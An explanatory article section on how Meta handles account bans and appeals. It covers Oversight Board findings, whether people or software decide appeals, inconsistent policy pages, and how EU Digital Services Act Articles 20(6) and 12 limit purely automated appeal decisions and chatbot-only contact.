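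The Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments that met its terms for submission, according to its *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026). Most came from users who didn't understand why they had lost an account or thought the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had accused them of posting child exploitation content when they had posted nothing like it. Some had opened a new account just to buy Meta Verified, and a few reported that Meta then disabled that account too, because banned users aren't allowed to create another.

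In the Board's decision, the complaint that banned users lack meaningful help comes from commenters, but MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* and Notebookcheck both present it as the Board's finding. The Board took such complaints seriously, and its member Michael McConnell wrote that banned users often find the appeal process "opaque, impractical or unavailable", according to Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook's AI* (2026). But the Board can't take appeals from these users, because its current rules only allow appeals about individual posts. It heard the bullseye case only because Meta referred it.

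In its decision, the Oversight Board also said that Meta's AI assistants might help explain the rules to users when they need them, as long as the answers matched the policies. But Meta currently gives conflicting accounts of its policies. On one page, it tells users that they may lose the ability to post for 30 days after five strikes, its term for recorded violations, and on another it puts the threshold for the same penalty at ten. An assistant that drew on these pages could give users either number, worded with equal certainty.

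Meta's public rules also don't explain what happens on Instagram. Meta told the Board that it doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. It only stops them from broadcasting live, a feature limited to users with more than 1,000 followers. Someone with 300 followers may therefore face no practical penalty between a warning and losing the account for good, which makes the quality of the appeal much more important.

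### Can a person review a case nobody can discuss?

Meta's March announcement promised that people would keep "a key role" in decisions such as appeals against disabled accounts. Constantin went further than the announcement, writing that Meta had said it would give AI more power to handle appeals. Notebookcheck overstated the promise in the other direction, writing that people would keep "the lead role".

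Meta's promise and the users' complaints can both be true. Suppose a woman appeals a ban, and an employee reviews her account and upholds the ban. Software then sends her a standard rejection, and when she asks about it, a chatbot repeats the result. She has dealt only with software, even though a person decided her appeal.

Conversely, a Meta Verified subscriber might reach a friendly human agent who can see only that the case is closed. Talking to that agent wouldn't get anyone to look at the ban again. Users who ask for "a human" often want both someone to talk to and someone to reconsider the decision, and Meta's sentence covers only the second.

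The phrase "a key role" in Meta's announcement doesn't make clear how much employees are involved in appeals. They could read every appeal, read only the difficult ones, or write the software's instructions and check samples of its work. Elsewhere in the announcement, Meta said its experts design, train and oversee its AI systems and make complex decisions themselves. Constantin reports that the people Meta later laid off included some who did this kind of work, so there may be fewer left to read appeals.

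The speed of a rejection is weak evidence of whether a person or software rejected the appeal. Ault's rejection within minutes looks automatic because a person is unlikely to have examined a 20-year-old account that fast, but a reviewer who sees only one flagged post might need less than a minute. Hanson waited a week, which could mean that her case sat in a queue for a person or that software processed it late.

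Meta could answer the question by publishing how many of these appeals a person decided, how many software decided alone, and how often each reversed the ban. Those numbers would still be ambiguous. If reviewers reversed only 1% of bans, nearly all the bans might be right, or the reviewers might be approving whatever the software recommended. An outside auditor could check by deciding a random sample of rejected appeals again from the beginning. The auditor would also need Meta's logs, which should show whether an employee opened each case, what they could see and whether they could overturn the ban.

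The Oversight Board asked platforms to tell users what part automation played in a penalty. With that information, Ault might have learned how Meta came to ban her. The Board also asked platforms to publish the number of disabled accounts by rule, region and language, but it didn't ask for the number of appeals that a person reviewed.

The Board said that sending the same case through the same automated process, with the same information, isn't an effective appeal. It wants users to be able to explain themselves in writing, and human reviewers to have priority in borderline cases. The Board accepts that AI can help with reviews, so it doesn't demand human review of every appeal. Automated review alone seems reasonable for a spam network with thousands of fake accounts, but it's harder to accept for someone Meta has accused of sharing child abuse images.

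### What Article 20(6) requires in the EU

European law is stricter than Meta's promise. Article 20 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) covers users' complaints about online platforms' decisions, such as removing a post or suspending an account. A platform must reverse its decision if a complaint gives good enough grounds. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide these complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not by automation alone, according to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a copy of that part of the Act.

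The rule applies to the decision on the complaint. It doesn't stop software from banning the account in the first place, and it still allows a support chatbot to do many tasks. The table gives a plain reading of the text, which a court might refine.

| What the chatbot does | Position under Article 20(6) |
|---|---|
| Resets a password or changes a setting | Not covered, because the user isn't challenging a moderation decision |
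| Explains a ban, passes on an appeal or reports its status | Allowed, because the chatbot doesn't decide the appeal |
| Recommends a result to a qualified employee | Probably allowed, if the employee can really disagree |
| Rejects an appeal with no staff supervision | Not allowed |

The assistant's announced appeal functions all seem to be permitted. Whether Meta's appeals comply depends on the system behind the assistant, which users can't see.

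The Act doesn't specify how closely staff must review the software's recommendations. An employee who approved 500 an hour would spend about seven seconds on each, which is supervision of a sort but would be unlikely to catch a case like Rodney's. "Supervision" might even allow an employee to oversee a system without opening every file, although that fits poorly with the ban on purely automated decisions.

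A reviewer also needs new information to consider. According to EUbusiness, the European Commission's preliminary view is that the appeal systems on Facebook and Instagram don't appear to let users give explanations or supporting evidence. If that's right, a user whose account was hacked may be unable to explain this in an appeal, and even a qualified employee could repeat the software's mistake.

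Article 20(6) doesn't entitle anyone to a conversation with that employee. Article 12 comes closer by requiring companies, according to Prighter, to give users a point of contact and a choice of ways to communicate that don't rely solely on automated tools. A chatbot therefore can't lawfully be the only way to contact Meta in the EU. But Meta's EU contact form produces an automated email, so users may not be able to tell whether anyone has read their message. Article 12 also doesn't require the person they reach to be able to restore an account.

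These rules should protect the Hansons, who live and work in Portugal, but not Ault, who is in Toronto. They also mean that Meta's reply to Hanson was misleading if it included nothing more about her options. Meta could refuse to review the ban again, but Article 20 requires platforms to tell users about out-of-court dispute bodies, which can review the case independently. The platform pays most of the cost. The main weakness of this process is that the decision doesn't bind the platform, as Notebookcheck points out.

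Such a body also needs to see what the user supposedly did. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists suspended accounts as part of that body's remit. Account bans were the biggest issue people brought to it in the year to March 2026. Meta supplied the relevant content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases, or about 2%, according to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline. Appeals Centre Europe said platforms were "unable or unwilling" to provide it in the great majority of suspension cases.

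Meta may have legal reasons to withhold some material, such as suspected child abuse images, but those reasons wouldn't explain withholding the posts behind an accusation of fraud. Without those posts, the Centre's human reviewers can't check the ban independently, even if the user can easily reach them.
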